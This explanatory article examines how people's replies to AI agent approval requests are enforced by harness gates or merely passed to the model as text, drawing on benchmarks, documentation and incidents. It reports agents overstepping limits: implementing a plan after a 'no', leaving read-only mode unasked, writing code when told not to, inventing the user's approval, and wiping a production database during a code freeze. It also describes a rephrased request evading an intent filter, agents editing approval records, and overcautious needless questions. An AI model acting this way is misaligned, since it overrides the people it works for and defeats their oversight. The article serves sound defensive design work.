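# Free-Text Replies and Binding Decisions in the Approval of AI Agent Actions

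## Approval requests and the two routes a reply can take

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, querying a database or sending email. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so many agent products can pause and ask a person to permit a specific action before it runs. This is called an *approval request*. The person may press a button or write a *free-text reply*, which can include conditions, corrections and reasons that a button can't convey. Whether the reply restricts what the agent does depends on which part of the software receives it.

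### The agent loop

A language model on its own only writes text. Turning that text into actions requires an ordinary program around the model, which engineers call the *harness*. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes how the harness sends the model a request, reads the output, carries out the actions the model asked for, returns the results, and repeats this until the work is done. The model asks for an action by writing a *tool call*, a structured request with named arguments to run a program or service. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, says that the model "never runs anything on its own".

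One trip around the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of the tools it may call.
2. The model answers with a tool call, for example a database tool and the query to run.
3. The harness runs the tool with those arguments.
4. The harness adds the tool's output to the conversation as text and sends everything back to the model.

The loop ends when the model writes an ordinary message instead of another tool call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the person types a new message, the harness appends it to the same prompt that already holds the tool outputs and the model's earlier calls. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant) that indicates how much weight it should get, but the model decides how much weight to give it.

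An approval request interrupts the loop between steps 2 and 3, after the model writes a tool call and before the tool runs. Letta's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) tools*, documentation for a platform for building agents, gives an example in which a user tells an agent to delete all test data from a database. The model writes a call to a tool named `database_write` with the query `DELETE FROM test_data`. The developer has marked that tool as needing approval, so the platform holds the call and sends a request containing the tool's name, the exact arguments and an identifier for the call. The agent cannot process any other message until someone answers.

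The query runs if the answer's `approve` field is true. If the field is false, the model receives an error message instead of a result, along with the person's reason if they gave one. In Letta's example, the person denies the call and writes that the agent should only delete records older than 30 days. The model then writes a narrower query, which the platform also stops for approval.

A *gate* holds the call. It is code in or below the harness that a tool call must pass before it can run. A gate makes sense only if the model's output is not treated as final, and Joshi builds this into the design by classing the model as untrusted and its output as "a request, not a decision".

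### A value for the gate, or text for the model

Letta's denial message sends the person's answer down two routes. The `false` sets a value that the gate checks, so it is a *binding decision*, a choice that the gate carries out regardless of how the model interprets it. The sentence about 30 days is an *advisory note*. It becomes text in the conversation, which the model reads before choosing its next action, and the gate does not check it.

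The two routes differ in whether the action could still run if the model misread the reply. In Letta's example, the query would not run even if the model mistook the denial for an approval, because the gate acts on the `false` regardless of how the model interprets it. But if the model misread "older than 30 days" as "newer than 30 days", it would write the wrong query, and the gate would not detect the error. The person might catch it, since the new query also needs approval, but that protection would come from the new binding decision, not from the note.

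The documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes the same distinction. A user can restrict the agent with permission rules, which name tools or commands to allow, deny or ask about, and Anthropic states that these rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". A user can also write instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads into the conversation at the start of every session. Anthropic describes these instructions as "context, not enforced configuration", and tells users to write a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, if they want to block an action regardless of what the model decides. A permission rule against pushing to the main branch therefore passes the test, at least for the forms of the command that the rule matches, while the same instruction in CLAUDE.md fails it.

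A person answering an agent's question often cannot tell which route their answer will take. Anthropic's toolkit for developers sends two kinds of question through one function, which pauses the agent until the application returns an answer. When the model tries to use a tool that has not yet been approved, the function must return "allow" or "deny", and code acts on it. When the question is about the task, such as which database to use for a new project, the function returns the person's selection or typed words, which Anthropic passes back to the model. An application could show both kinds of question in the same box with the same text field. The model may also end its turn with a follow-up question in prose, as Bolin notes. No action is then waiting at the approval gate, because the model has not written a tool call, and the person's "no" becomes the next item in the prompt.

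If the model misreads a typed answer and then writes a tool call that needs approval, the gate stops the call and the person gets another chance to decide. The risk arises when the typed answer is the last check, either because the tool never needed approval or because an earlier "always allow" already covers it. Applying the test therefore means tracing the reply all the way to the action. It also helps to test each part of a reply separately, since one sentence can contain a part that binds and a part that only advises.

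### "Yes, but only on staging, and after tonight's backup"

For example, an agent working on a company's order system might try to run a database migration, which changes the database's structure, such as by splitting one column into two. The model writes a tool call such as `run_migration(target="production")`, where production is the live system that customers use. The harness pauses the call and sends an approval request to a person, who replies, "Yes, but only on staging, and after tonight's backup." Staging is the copy of the system on which the team tests changes.

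Any colleague would understand that the person approves the migration but wants it run elsewhere and later. In effect, the person has refused the exact call in front of them.

A yes/no button doesn't let the person specify where or when the migration should run. "Yes" runs it in production now, which is what the person set out to prevent. "No" prevents that but falsely tells the agent that the person doesn't want the migration. The agent also cannot tell from a "no" whether production is off limits, the timing is wrong or the whole plan is bad. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that tools should let people distinguish between denying a single action and ruling out an entire approach.

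The text route keeps every word. If the harness passes the sentence to the model with no gate behind it, a model that reads it correctly will wait for the backup and then migrate staging. If the model acts on the "yes" and ignores the rest, it will migrate production immediately, with no backup from that night to restore. It might also follow only one of the conditions, migrating staging before the backup or production after it. Or it might do everything correctly on staging and then treat that success as permission to continue to the live system. How often models make such mistakes has to be measured, but any rate above zero is a design problem because a single misreading here can change the live database.

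Having code interpret the sentence does not solve the problem either. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system for preventing risky tool calls that checks the user's last three messages for consent. By default, it matches words such as "yes", "sure", "ok" and "go ahead", and in English a negation before the word of consent cancels the match. As described, this rule would count the reply about staging as consent, because it opens with "yes" and no negation precedes it. Anthropic's sample code for tool approvals treats any input other than "y" as a denial, so the same reply would block the migration. Denial is clearly the better mistake. Both programs pass the test in a narrow sense, since the model's reading cannot change the result, but they reduce the reply to a yes or no and so lose its conditions.

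Anthropic advises programmers that if they catch themselves writing a pattern match to extract a decision from a model's output, the decision should have been a structured call. The same advice seems to apply just as well to the person's reply.

Claude Code lets a person add a comment to their choice. Suppose the model asks to run a production migration and the person types "only on staging, after tonight's backup". If they pick "Yes", the harness runs the migration first and sends the comment to the model after the result, too late to apply the conditions. If they pick "No", the harness blocks the call and gives the model the comment as the reason for the denial, and the model carries on working. "No" is therefore the safer button for this reply, even though the person's first word was "yes". However, only the block on this call is binding, and the model receives the staging and backup conditions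 as advice. If it next proposes a migration on staging at four in the afternoon, the person has to remember the backup themselves, and can act on it only if the harness asks again.

Software can make some parts of a rich reply binding more easily than others. In the example, "only on staging" corresponds to an argument of the tool call, which code can compare with a permitted value. "After tonight's backup" is harder. A gate would need to identify which backup job the person meant and detect when it has finished, and someone would have to decide whether a backup that ended with errors counts. If the person had added a reason, such as that the last migration locked the orders table for an hour, a gate would have nothing in it to check. The reason is useful only to something that can read it, and a form that discarded it to be strict would make the agent worse at its job.

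### How common approval requests are

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, from coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to frameworks such as LangChain, with which developers build agents of their own. They counted how many offer each of several ways for a person to control an agent's security. Three are widespread:

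| Mechanism | What the person does | Systems (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | Sets in advance which tools, files and networks the agent can reach | 16 (76%) |
| Runtime approval | Answers approval requests while the agent works | 15 (71%) |
| Policy specification | Writes rules for the agent's behaviour | 14 (67%) |

The categories overlap, and many systems offer two or all three. Most of the 15 systems with runtime approval request approval for single commands or calls, as in the migration example. Only 5 of the 59 academic papers in the survey propose a form of runtime approval, while 13 propose a form of policy specification.

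Wang and colleagues counted a system if it ships at least one mechanism of this kind, so a system can be among the 15 even if many of its users have switched the requests off. Claude Code, for example, has a mode that skips permission prompts and another in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the person. The counts are based on public documentation, engineering blogs and similar material. Two researchers independently coded a random fifth of the papers and systems, then one coded the rest and the other spot-checked the work.

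The 14 systems counted as having written policies do not all enforce them. Wang and colleagues sorted the policy mechanisms by what makes the agent comply, and for 5 of the 14 they found nothing beyond the model's own compliance. These include CLAUDE.md and the rules files of Cursor, another coding agent. Developers who use a configuration language tend to get a deterministic engine that applies their rules, while end users who write plain sentences tend to get a model that reads them. If the team in the example had put "no production migrations before the nightly backup" in a file like CLAUDE.md months earlier, it would have been no more binding than the reply typed tonight.

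## How a model interprets a free-text reply

When a person's "no" goes to the model as text, it becomes the last few words of a prompt that may run to thousands of lines. The model has no separate input for answers to its questions. It processes the whole prompt and generates a continuation, which could be an acknowledgement, another question, or the tool call that the person refused.

### What the reply competes with

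Part of the prompt is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company behind the harness writes before the conversation starts. Most users never see it, and it can cover when to ask for permission. Milco, in *Proceed Without Asking*, quotes a passage from Claude Code's system prompt which tells the model that the user is not watching and that stopping to ask for permission holds up the task. The passage tells the model to "proceed without asking" if an action is reversible and serves the user's original request, but to stop for destructive actions and real changes of scope. Claude Code inserts the passage only under some configurations. Milco found it active on a personal machine, while the agent on a work account denied having it.

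Milco was in fact watching, and added a section to CLAUDE.md to declare the passage void. The model now receives both texts, neither of which is binding, and has to weigh one against the other.

Earlier requests, file contents, command output, and the harness's messages about its own state also accumulate during the session. The amount of text may matter too. In *Opus 4.6 writing code in plan mode*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, one commenter advises starting a fresh chat when returning to planning, saying that a large prior context makes the model more likely to act instead of plan. Nobody in the thread measured this, but it's plausible, because after fifty turns of editing files, another edit is a likely continuation.

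### A refusal lowers a probability

A language model writes its output in small pieces called tokens. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running the model picks one, usually with some randomness. A "no" in the prompt makes the tokens that would begin the refused tool call much less likely but still possible, whereas a gate that receives `false` always blocks the call.

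The same model can make different decisions when given the same words. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked ten models whether an agent should take a proposed action in each of 156 short scenarios, repeating each scenario five times. Claude Opus 4.8, the most consistent model, gave the same answer all five times on 93.6% of the scenarios. The least consistent, a preview of Qwen 3.6 27B, did so on 52.6%. These figures aren't misreading rates, because the scenarios contain no refusals and the people who labelled them disagreed about nearly half.

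Small error rates add up when people refuse often. Suppose that a model carries out a refused action with probability *p* each time, and that the errors are independent. Over *n* refusals, the chance of at least one unwanted action is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model misread 1% of refusals as approvals, a rate invented for illustration, the chance of at least one unwanted action in 100 refusals would be about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Someone who refuses five actions each working day would reach 100 refusals in about four weeks. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be about 10% after 100 refusals and 63% after 1,000.

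In practice, misreadings are probably not independent, because a phrase that confuses the model once in a particular harness will tend to confuse it again. The average is still one unwanted action per 100 refusals, but the errors affect fewer people, each of whom sees several. Most of the unwanted actions might be harmless, such as an edit that takes a minute to undo, but nobody can choose which refusals the model misreads.

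### "Shall I implement it?" "No"

In *Shall i implement it?*, the programmer bretonium (2026) posted an exchange from March in which Claude Opus 4.6, running in a coding agent, asked whether to implement a plan. The programmer answered "no", but the model implemented it.

Many readers suspected that the screenshot left something out. One commenter on bretonium's page guessed that the model had earlier instructions to go ahead without asking. In a discussion on the forum Hacker News, copied on frontpage, others guessed that a project file contained an instruction to second-guess the user's responses, or that the user had told the model to treat "no" as "yes". In reply, bretonium posted the full session, and one commenter reported reading about 4,000 lines of it.

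Another commenter quoted the reasoning in which the model decided to act. The model notes that the user answered "no" to its question, then suggests that the user was objecting to being asked for permission and meant "just do it, stop asking". It starts to re-read and finds a harness message saying that the mode had changed from plan to build and that the agent was "no longer in read-only mode". The model takes this as confirmation that the user wants the work done without further questions.

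The text that the model cited was a status message and contained no instruction to ignore refusals. Commenters identified the harness as OpenCode, a coding agent that can run Claude. OpenCode's documentation describes two built-in agents, a read-only one called "plan" for analysis and a default one called "build" with full access. The user switches between them with the Tab key. One commenter guessed that the user had switched to build and then typed "no". In the frontpage thread, bretonium explained the "no" by writing, "i decided that i don't want this functionality."

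The model registered the "no" and tried to identify what it referred to, but picked the wrong target. This error is more worrying than overlooking a negation, because making the word more noticeable wouldn't have prevented it.

Several commenters defended the model, noting that in many coding agents a user approves a plan by switching out of plan mode, so the model had received an approval through the mode switch and a refusal in the reply. Some added that any reply implies there is work to do, because a user who wanted nothing done would not have replied. Others answered that a yes/no question has to allow for "no", and that a person who was unsure would have asked what the user wanted instead.

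The second group has the better argument. If "no" can mean "stop asking and do it", the question had no short answer that would have stopped the work. Asking again would also have been less trouble than guessing wrong, since another question takes a few seconds to answer and an unwanted feature has to be found and removed. But the first group is right that the harness contributed. Plan mode, if it works as OpenCode describes it, would have prevented the edits regardless of how the model interpreted the reply, but the harness had lifted that restriction by the time the "no" arrived. The switch to build mode was the only binding setting in the session, and it allowed the edits.

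One session cannot show how often this happens. A model's written reasoning may also not fully explain why it acted, so the status message is the most likely cause but unproven. Opus 4.6 is also older than the Opus 4.8 in Pochampally's tests.

### Kinds of misreading

The March case is an error of *polarity*, in which a refusal works as an approval. This is the worst kind of error because the person gets what they tried to prevent. There are at least four other kinds.

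A model can mistake *which action the reply is about*. In *I can't believe this bug is back again*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user was working with Opus 4.6 in Cursor's read-only planning mode. The agent asked about the scope of the work, and the user answered. The agent then called a tool that switched it from planning to acting, though the user had neither requested nor approved the switch, and the user had to step in before it modified files. The model treated an answer about what the work should include as permission to start it. The harness is again partly at fault, because a read-only mode is a weak restriction if the model can leave it by calling a tool itself.

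*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts what people contribute to an agent's work into clarification, which supplies missing information; feedback, which corrects intermediate results; and control, which approves, vetoes or changes an action. In these terms, the Cursor user gave a clarification, and the agent treated it as control. Typed sentences aren't labelled by type, and many do two of these things at once.

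A model can act on a message without following the *conditions* in it. A commenter in the frontpage thread often asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to read some code and suggest causes for a bug, adding in capitals that it should not write any code. The agent regularly tried to write code anyway, and the commenter found that no amount of emphasis stopped it. Google later solved the problem by adding a planning mode to the harness.

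*Timing* is also a condition, but a model can misread it in a different way because it has to connect the words to events outside the conversation. Suppose the person answers the earlier request to migrate the database with "Yes, after the nightly backup." At four in the afternoon, the model finds last night's successful backup in the log and starts the migration. This fits the literal wording of the reply, but the person meant the next backup.

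Finally, a model can take *a question as a command*. Another commenter in the thread said they had asked whether the team could change a button from red to blue, and the agent changed it. The commenter admitted to wanting the change, and others pointed out that people phrase requests as questions all the time. Somebody who asks "can you tell me what time it is?" wants to know the time. Models treat such questions as requests because that guess is usually right, but it is wrong when the person only wants an answer. One user in the thread had started ending questions with a sentence in capitals forbidding edits and commands.

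An agent can also fail by inventing the user's reply. One commenter had seen an agent ask whether to go ahead, write the user's "yes" itself, and begin. A gate would not accept this as an approval, because it takes its value from the user's interface, not from the model's text. Without a gate, only the user can notice that they never said yes.

### Judging an action and taking it

Anecdotes can show what kinds of misreading exist but not how often they occur. Pochampally's benchmark comes closer to measuring that. Each of its 156 scenarios has an instruction, some context and one proposed tool call, and the model chooses among acting, asking for permission, asking for a missing fact and refusing. Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs in which a single feature is meant to change: whether the user asked for the action, how much is at stake, whether the action is reversible, or who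 will see the result. In one pair, the instruction is to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, and the proposed action either moves a thumbnail to the trash or deletes it permanently.

Whether the user had asked for the action had the most effect on whether the models acted. In one pair, the proposed action is to move a meeting to 3 p.m. The user either tells the agent to move it or says to review the calendar for conflicts and report back. Across the pairs of this type, removing the request lowered every model's rate of acting by 78 to 100 percentage points. In these pairs, the models distinguished "tell me about it" from "do it" quite sharply, which seems at odds with the complaint about the button.

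Part of the explanation may be that the complaint concerns agents at work. Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios again as tasks in a sandbox with 15 simulated tools. The prompt no longer showed the proposed action, so each model had to work out for itself what to do, and it could send the user a question at any point. All ten models asked the user less often than they had said they would:

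| Model | Chose to ask for permission when judging (%) | Ended by asking when acting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6 | 14.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B (preview) | 23.4 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8 | 4.6 |
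| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0 | 0.4 |

The two settings differ in whether the model sees the proposed action, in the format of its answer, and in whether the prompt mentions permission. Pochampally notes that the experiment cannot show which of these differences matters. Even so, a developer who shows a model a list of risky actions and asks "would you check with me first?" will come away too optimistic.

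The wording of the question also affects whether a model acts. Pochampally gave the models the same 48 decisions in five equivalent formats, and the largest shift in how often a model acted ranged from 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. If rephrasing a menu of options can change a model's decisions, one status message in a long session could plausibly do so too.

### What models do with a plain "yes"

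When an agent in the sandbox ended by asking the user a question, Pochampally sent a fixed reply, "Yes, go ahead with that action", and let the agent continue. This produced 227 continuations from the eight models whose sandbox runs were complete. Before looking at the results, Pochampally sorted the agents' questions by whether a "yes" would answer them.

Of the 227 questions, 120 asked only for permission, and the model then called the tool in 117 of those cases (97.5%). The other 107 questions offered alternatives, asked about timing, or mixed a request for permission with a request for information. The model called the tool after 65.0% of the questions offering alternatives, 33.3% of the timing questions and 75.0% of the mixed ones.

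Pochampally reads the low figures as a sign that a plain "yes" doesn't answer such questions, which seems right. A model that asks "now or tonight?" and gets "yes" should ask again, and many did. But by subtraction, models called the tool in 65 of the 107 cases where the reply left something open. Some of those replies were probably clear enough in context, since "that action" can point to one option more than another. Where they weren't, the model made the choice itself, and the person would have had no sign that their "yes" had settled something they never considered.

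These continuations test only approvals. A model that reliably acts on "yes" might do so because it interprets "yes" as approval, or because it tends to act on any reply. The test would also need refusals, such as "no", to distinguish between these explanations.

### Measurements of "no" and of changed instructions

In a smaller study in an appendix to *DelegationBench*, Pochampally gave models from five families a task and a standing policy on which actions needed approval. Twelve templates covered files, calendars, messages and configuration. When a model asked for approval, the reply was an approval, a denial, or an approval with a change, such as moving a draft report to the trash instead of deleting it permanently. A program then inspected the final state of the simulated system, so a model could not pass just by promising to comply.

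No model took the denied action in any of the 268 valid denial episodes. This is the most direct evidence available here on whether models obey a refusal. It also means the March case is atypical of how models behave when they ask a clear question and get a clear "no".

Pochampally found no failures in 268 trials, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. The upper end of Pochampally's 95% confidence interval is 1.41%, and for a single model family, with about 54 trials, it is 6.64%. At a rate of 1.41%, the earlier formula gives about a 76% chance of at least one unwanted action over 100 refusals. If models carried out 1% of refused actions, a test of this size would still find no failures about 7% of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% by the same method would require around 3,800 refusals without a failure.

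Some of the denials were also easy to obey. In three of the twelve templates, the prompt omitted the text of the message the agent was supposed to send. Models given those prompts nearly always asked again even after an approval, so a denial had little action to prevent. Pochampally corrected the prompts for the approvals and the changed instructions but did not rerun the denials. The study also tested clear denials in short, controlled episodes, while the reported failures come from messier sessions such as bretonium's, which had thousands of lines and a contradictory mode change.

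The models also did well when the reply changed the instruction, though the samples were smaller. With the corrected message templates, four of the five families carried out exactly the changed action in all 15 episodes, and GPT-OSS did so in 13 of 15. Oddly, the models did worse on plain approvals. Claude acted on 10 of 15 and GPT-OSS on 6 of 15, and in the remaining episodes they asked again, which wastes the person's time but does no harm.

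A changed instruction of this kind, much like "only on staging", replaces one action with another that the agent can take immediately. The study includes nothing like "after tonight's backup", which requires the model to hold the approval until something else happens. A measured rate for that kind of reply would be useful, because typing freely offers the greatest advantage over pressing a button in those cases.

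Wu and colleagues include vetoes among the replies a person can give in HAS-Bench, but their main results measure whether the work succeeds. Treating the person as an equal partner rescued up to 65.4% of the tasks that failed when the agent worked alone, which is a good reason to let people write more than "yes" or "no". Pochampally describes AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks built from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and less often when they had asked the user first. Those figures include agents that nobody had told "no", so they aren't misreading rates either.

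### When the rule is explicit

Much of this trouble seems to come from ambiguity rather than an inability to follow instructions. Pochampally tested three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) on 96 cases in which a written policy settles the answer. Under one calendar policy, the agent may move a meeting that only employees attend, as long as its time slot isn't protected. The prompt states who is attending and whether the slot is protected.

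With policies in ordinary English, the models reached 97.3% to 100% balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on cases where they should act and on cases where they should ask. Rewriting the policies in a structured, logical form did not reliably improve the results. Pochampally attributes the errors to unnecessary questions, which the models asked because details about legal holds or reviews made them overcautious, though the rule mentioned neither. In the 324 trials where the English policy required approval, no model attempted the action without it. The models also decided correctly every time at 17 decision points adapted from a retail customer service benchmark.

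A serious argument for free text is that a current model will nearly always apply a complete rule, and the form of the rule hardly matters. People also disagree about the ambiguous cases. The three computer science students who labelled Pochampally's scenarios were unanimous on only 79 of 156, so some apparent model errors are on questions without an agreed answer. For the same reason, the common advice in the frontpage thread to follow a "no" with what the agent should do instead is probably sound. A reply such as "No, I've dropped this feature, leave the files as they are" would have been much harder to explain away.

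But people answering an approval request rarely write complete rules. They write "no", or "fine but not the live one", and count on the reader to supply the rest. When someone answers "yes" to one deletion, it may be unclear whether the approval also covers the next nine. The test cases also stated every relevant fact, while a real condition can require the model to find out whether a backup has finished. If the model gets that wrong, understanding the rule correctly doesn't help. In a long session, the harness can also drop the rule when it shortens the context. A second model that checks the first one's actions against the conversation has to interpret the same incomplete sentences.

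Misreading a typed reply is most dangerous when the reply is the last check before an action that nobody can undo, because the person learns that their "no" was misread only from the results. Careful wording makes a misreading less likely, but people are less inclined to write carefully after answering several requests, when a single word seems clear enough.

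## How code enforces a fixed decision

A button spares people from wording a refusal carefully, but only if ordinary code enforces the refusal. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on permissions for agents, describes a failure from July 2025 in which no code enforced an instruction to the agent. SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had repeatedly told it that the code was frozen. The agent ran `npm run db:push` anyway, which changed the live database and erased the records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The freeze was only a sentence in the prompt, and the agent had a working credential for production. The lecture proposes a gate that releases an action with serious consequences only after a person has approved that exact action.

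### The gate as an algorithm

Take the agent that wants to call `run_migration(target="production")`. A gate can handle the call in seven steps:

1. Intercept the call before anything runs.
2. Store it as pending, with its exact arguments, a digest of the call and an expiry time.
3. Show the stored call to a person whose identity the software has checked.
4. Record "approve" or "deny" beside the digest, and count any other answer as "deny".
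5. When a call is about to run, compute its digest and compare it with the stored one.
6. Mark the approval as used, then run the call once.
7. If any check fails, run nothing and return an error to the model.

A *digest* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The UT Austin lecture uses a method called SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 256 bits. Changing a single character of the input gives a completely different result. If *a* is the call that the person approved, *c* is the call about to run and H is the digest function, the gate runs *c* only if

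decision = approve, and H(*c*) = H(*a*), and now < expiry, and the approval is unused.

The comparison in step 5 matters because the model may write the call again between the question and the action. If the new call has a different target or adds an option that skips a safety check, the digests differ and the call fails. Harmless changes can also make the call fail. For example, reordering the arguments changes the digest unless the gate sorts them first. The person then has to answer again, which is a minor inconvenience.

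An approval is *single-use* if it covers only one attempt, so that a retry needs a new one even if the first attempt seems to have failed. A migration that fails halfway may already have changed some tables, and running it again on the altered database is a different action. A payment may have gone through even though the confirmation got lost. The UT Austin design gives each approval a random number that the gate accepts only once, and the approval expires after 15 minutes. The gate has to mark the number as used before it runs the call. Otherwise, a crash between the two steps would leave a valid approval for a call that had already run.

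Steps 4 and 7 make the gate *fail closed*, meaning it blocks the action whenever something is missing, unclear or broken. Anthropic's sample code for tool approvals accepts only "y", so it treats "yes" as a denial. A user who meant to approve can answer again.

None of this helps if the model can write to the record of decisions. Many agents can run shell commands on the same machine as the harness, and an agent that can edit the file of approvals can approve its own calls. Claude Code's file tools prompt for approval before editing the user's settings files, which can hold permission rules, and in October 2026 Anthropic extended this check to the local copy of an organisation's settings. A message from another agent could also be mistaken for the user's approval. Claude Code lets one agent direct another, but according to Anthropic's *v2.1.198* release notes, it never treats an agent's message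 as the user's approval.

A gate enforces an accidental click just as it enforces a deliberate decision, so the record also has to reflect something the person meant to do. In a Hacker News thread about Claude Code, several users complained that a click meant only to bring the terminal window to the front had selected an answer, and one said that such clicks had counted as approvals.

### The order of checks in the Claude Agent SDK

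In the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on Claude Code's harness, the function that pauses the agent and returns "allow" or "deny" is a callback named `canUseTool`, which the developer writes. Anthropic puts it last in a series of six checks:

| Order | Check | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hooks (the developer's own scripts) | A hook can deny the call, but its "allow" does not skip the deny and ask rules |
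| 2 | Deny rules | A match blocks the call in every permission mode |
| 3 | Ask rules | A match sends the call straight to the callback, even in the mode that bypasses permissions |
| 4 | Permission mode | Some modes approve the call here, and others pass it on |
| 5 | Allow rules | A match runs the call without a question |
| 6 | `canUseTool` callback | The application returns "allow" or "deny" |

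An exception at step 3 is a mode called `dontAsk`, which turns every question into a denial, including questions that "ask" rules would have raised. If hooks return different answers, Anthropic gives "deny" priority over the others.

Because the deny rules are checked early, a careless choice of mode can't override them. The callback comes last, so any call that an earlier check approves never reaches it. If a developer writes a callback that shows every migration to a person, and a colleague later adds `run_migration` to the allow rules to speed up a test, the next production migration runs at step 5 without anyone being asked to approve it. Anthropic warns that checks in the callback are "silently bypassed" this way. The TypeScript version of the toolkit prints a warning about some of these configurations, but it can't detect allow rules that come from settings files.

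`allowed_tools` only approves the listed tools in advance, though its name can lead developers to mistake it for a complete list of what the agent may use. If a developer lists only `Read` and also bypasses permissions, the agent can still run shell commands and edit files.

Anthropic advises developers to put any check that must cover every call in a hook, since hooks run first. Until recently, hooks in the toolkit failed open, meaning that the action went ahead if a hook callback broke. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic added an optional setting that makes a broken callback block the action. A missing `canUseTool` callback is less dangerous. In the default mode, Claude Code denies a call that needs approval if nothing can approve it. In the similar toolkit described in Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input*, the request fails.

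Unlike the seven steps, the callback seems to have no digest, and in the simplest case it doesn't need one, because the process that sent the question keeps the original call in memory and runs that same call when the answer arrives. Each new call goes through the checks again, so a plain "allow" covers one call.

### Pausing for longer than a process can wait

Anthropic lets the callback stay pending indefinitely, but the program has to keep running while it waits. If the answer may take too long for that, a hook can return "defer", and the program exits and later resumes from a saved session. Other toolkits save the call by default, and they need a way to verify that the call that comes back is the one the person approved.

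AI SDK's *Tool Approvals*, the documentation of a TypeScript toolkit, describes a pause split into two calls to the agent. The first call returns an approval request instead of running the tool. The application gets a decision, adds it to the message history and calls the agent again. This second call either runs the tool or tells the model about the denial. In the usual web chat, the server stores nothing between the two calls and rebuilds the conversation from what the browser sends. Anyone who controls the browser could therefore insert an approval for a tool call that the server never submitted for approval.

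An optional secret key fixes this weakness. When the server issues a request, it uses the key to compute a signature over the tool's name, the call's identifier and the arguments. It later rejects any approval with a missing or incorrect signature. The signature works like the digest, except that only a holder of the key can produce a valid signature. It proves that the server asked about this exact call, but not that a person read the question, because the browser still supplies the "approved" value. The documentation doesn't list an expiry time among the things the signature covers. The server checks its own rules again before running the tool, and a denial at that point overrides even a correctly signed approval.

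In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide to securing agents, Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes a pattern that moves the decision out of the agent's program. It uses Step Functions, a service that runs multi-step workflows. The workflow pauses and issues a token that identifies the waiting task. A separate approval application receives the token, shows the decision to a reviewer, and uses the token to report success or failure back to the workflow. The application holds the credentials for reporting the result, and AWS advises that it log who decided and when. Of these designs, this one looks the hardest for an agent to subvert, because rewriting its own message history would not give the agent access to the approval application. It also takes the most work to set up, and a programmer who approves edits on their own laptop would gain little from it.

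Some agents write a short program that uses several tools instead of making one tool call at a time, so the gate has to inspect the program. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM's agent CUGA does this. After the model generates code, the harness scans it for tools that need approval and, if it finds one, pauses until a person approves. In the paper's demonstration, an earlier filter on the user's intent blocks a request to delete every contact in a customer database. A simulated attacker then rephrases the request and gets past the filter. The model writes code to drop a database, but the scan stops it. Rewording a request makes it much harder for the filter to recognise its meaning than for the scan to find a tool's name in the code. If someone configures CUGA to approve such calls automatically, the pause gives no protection.

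### When nobody answers

Reviewers may also not reply at all, which is the most common outcome when an agent works overnight. A gate that waits for a value needs no extra code for this case, because the call stays pending. But the agent could then wait forever, and AWS lists approval workflows without a timeout among the common mistakes. A designer who adds a timeout must decide what happens when it expires. The UT Austin lecture tells programmers never to convert "operator unavailable" into implied permission. AWS suggests asking a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, typically blocking the operation. The model shouldn't control the timeout. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, allows ten minutes for approval of certain calls, and nothing the model writes in a call's arguments can change that limit.

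In July 2026, Claude Code briefly treated silence as permission to continue, though only in one kind of dialog. The model uses a tool named `AskUserQuestion` to ask the user multiple-choice questions during a task. In version 2.1.198, released on 1 July, the tool stopped waiting for an answer after 60 seconds. *Claude Code* (Alders, 2026), a programmer's account of the episode, reproduces the output of one of his sessions. The dialog displayed "No response after 60s — continued without an answer", and the model wrote that the user had stepped away and that it would use its best judgment.

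Some of these users were still at the keyboard. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) is a report by a user who was still choosing an approach when the agent picked one and started work, which happened three times in one day. The report is dated 9 July, after Anthropic had fixed the problem, so the user had probably not updated yet.

The release notes for 2.1.198 do not mention the change. A user filed a bug report within about six hours of the release, and it received 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments. Version 2.1.200, released on 3 July, turned the timer off by default. Alders had Claude Code compile this timeline from public records, but its main points have stronger support than that. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, wrote on Hacker News that the change was his, and that it should have been opt-in and in the changelog.

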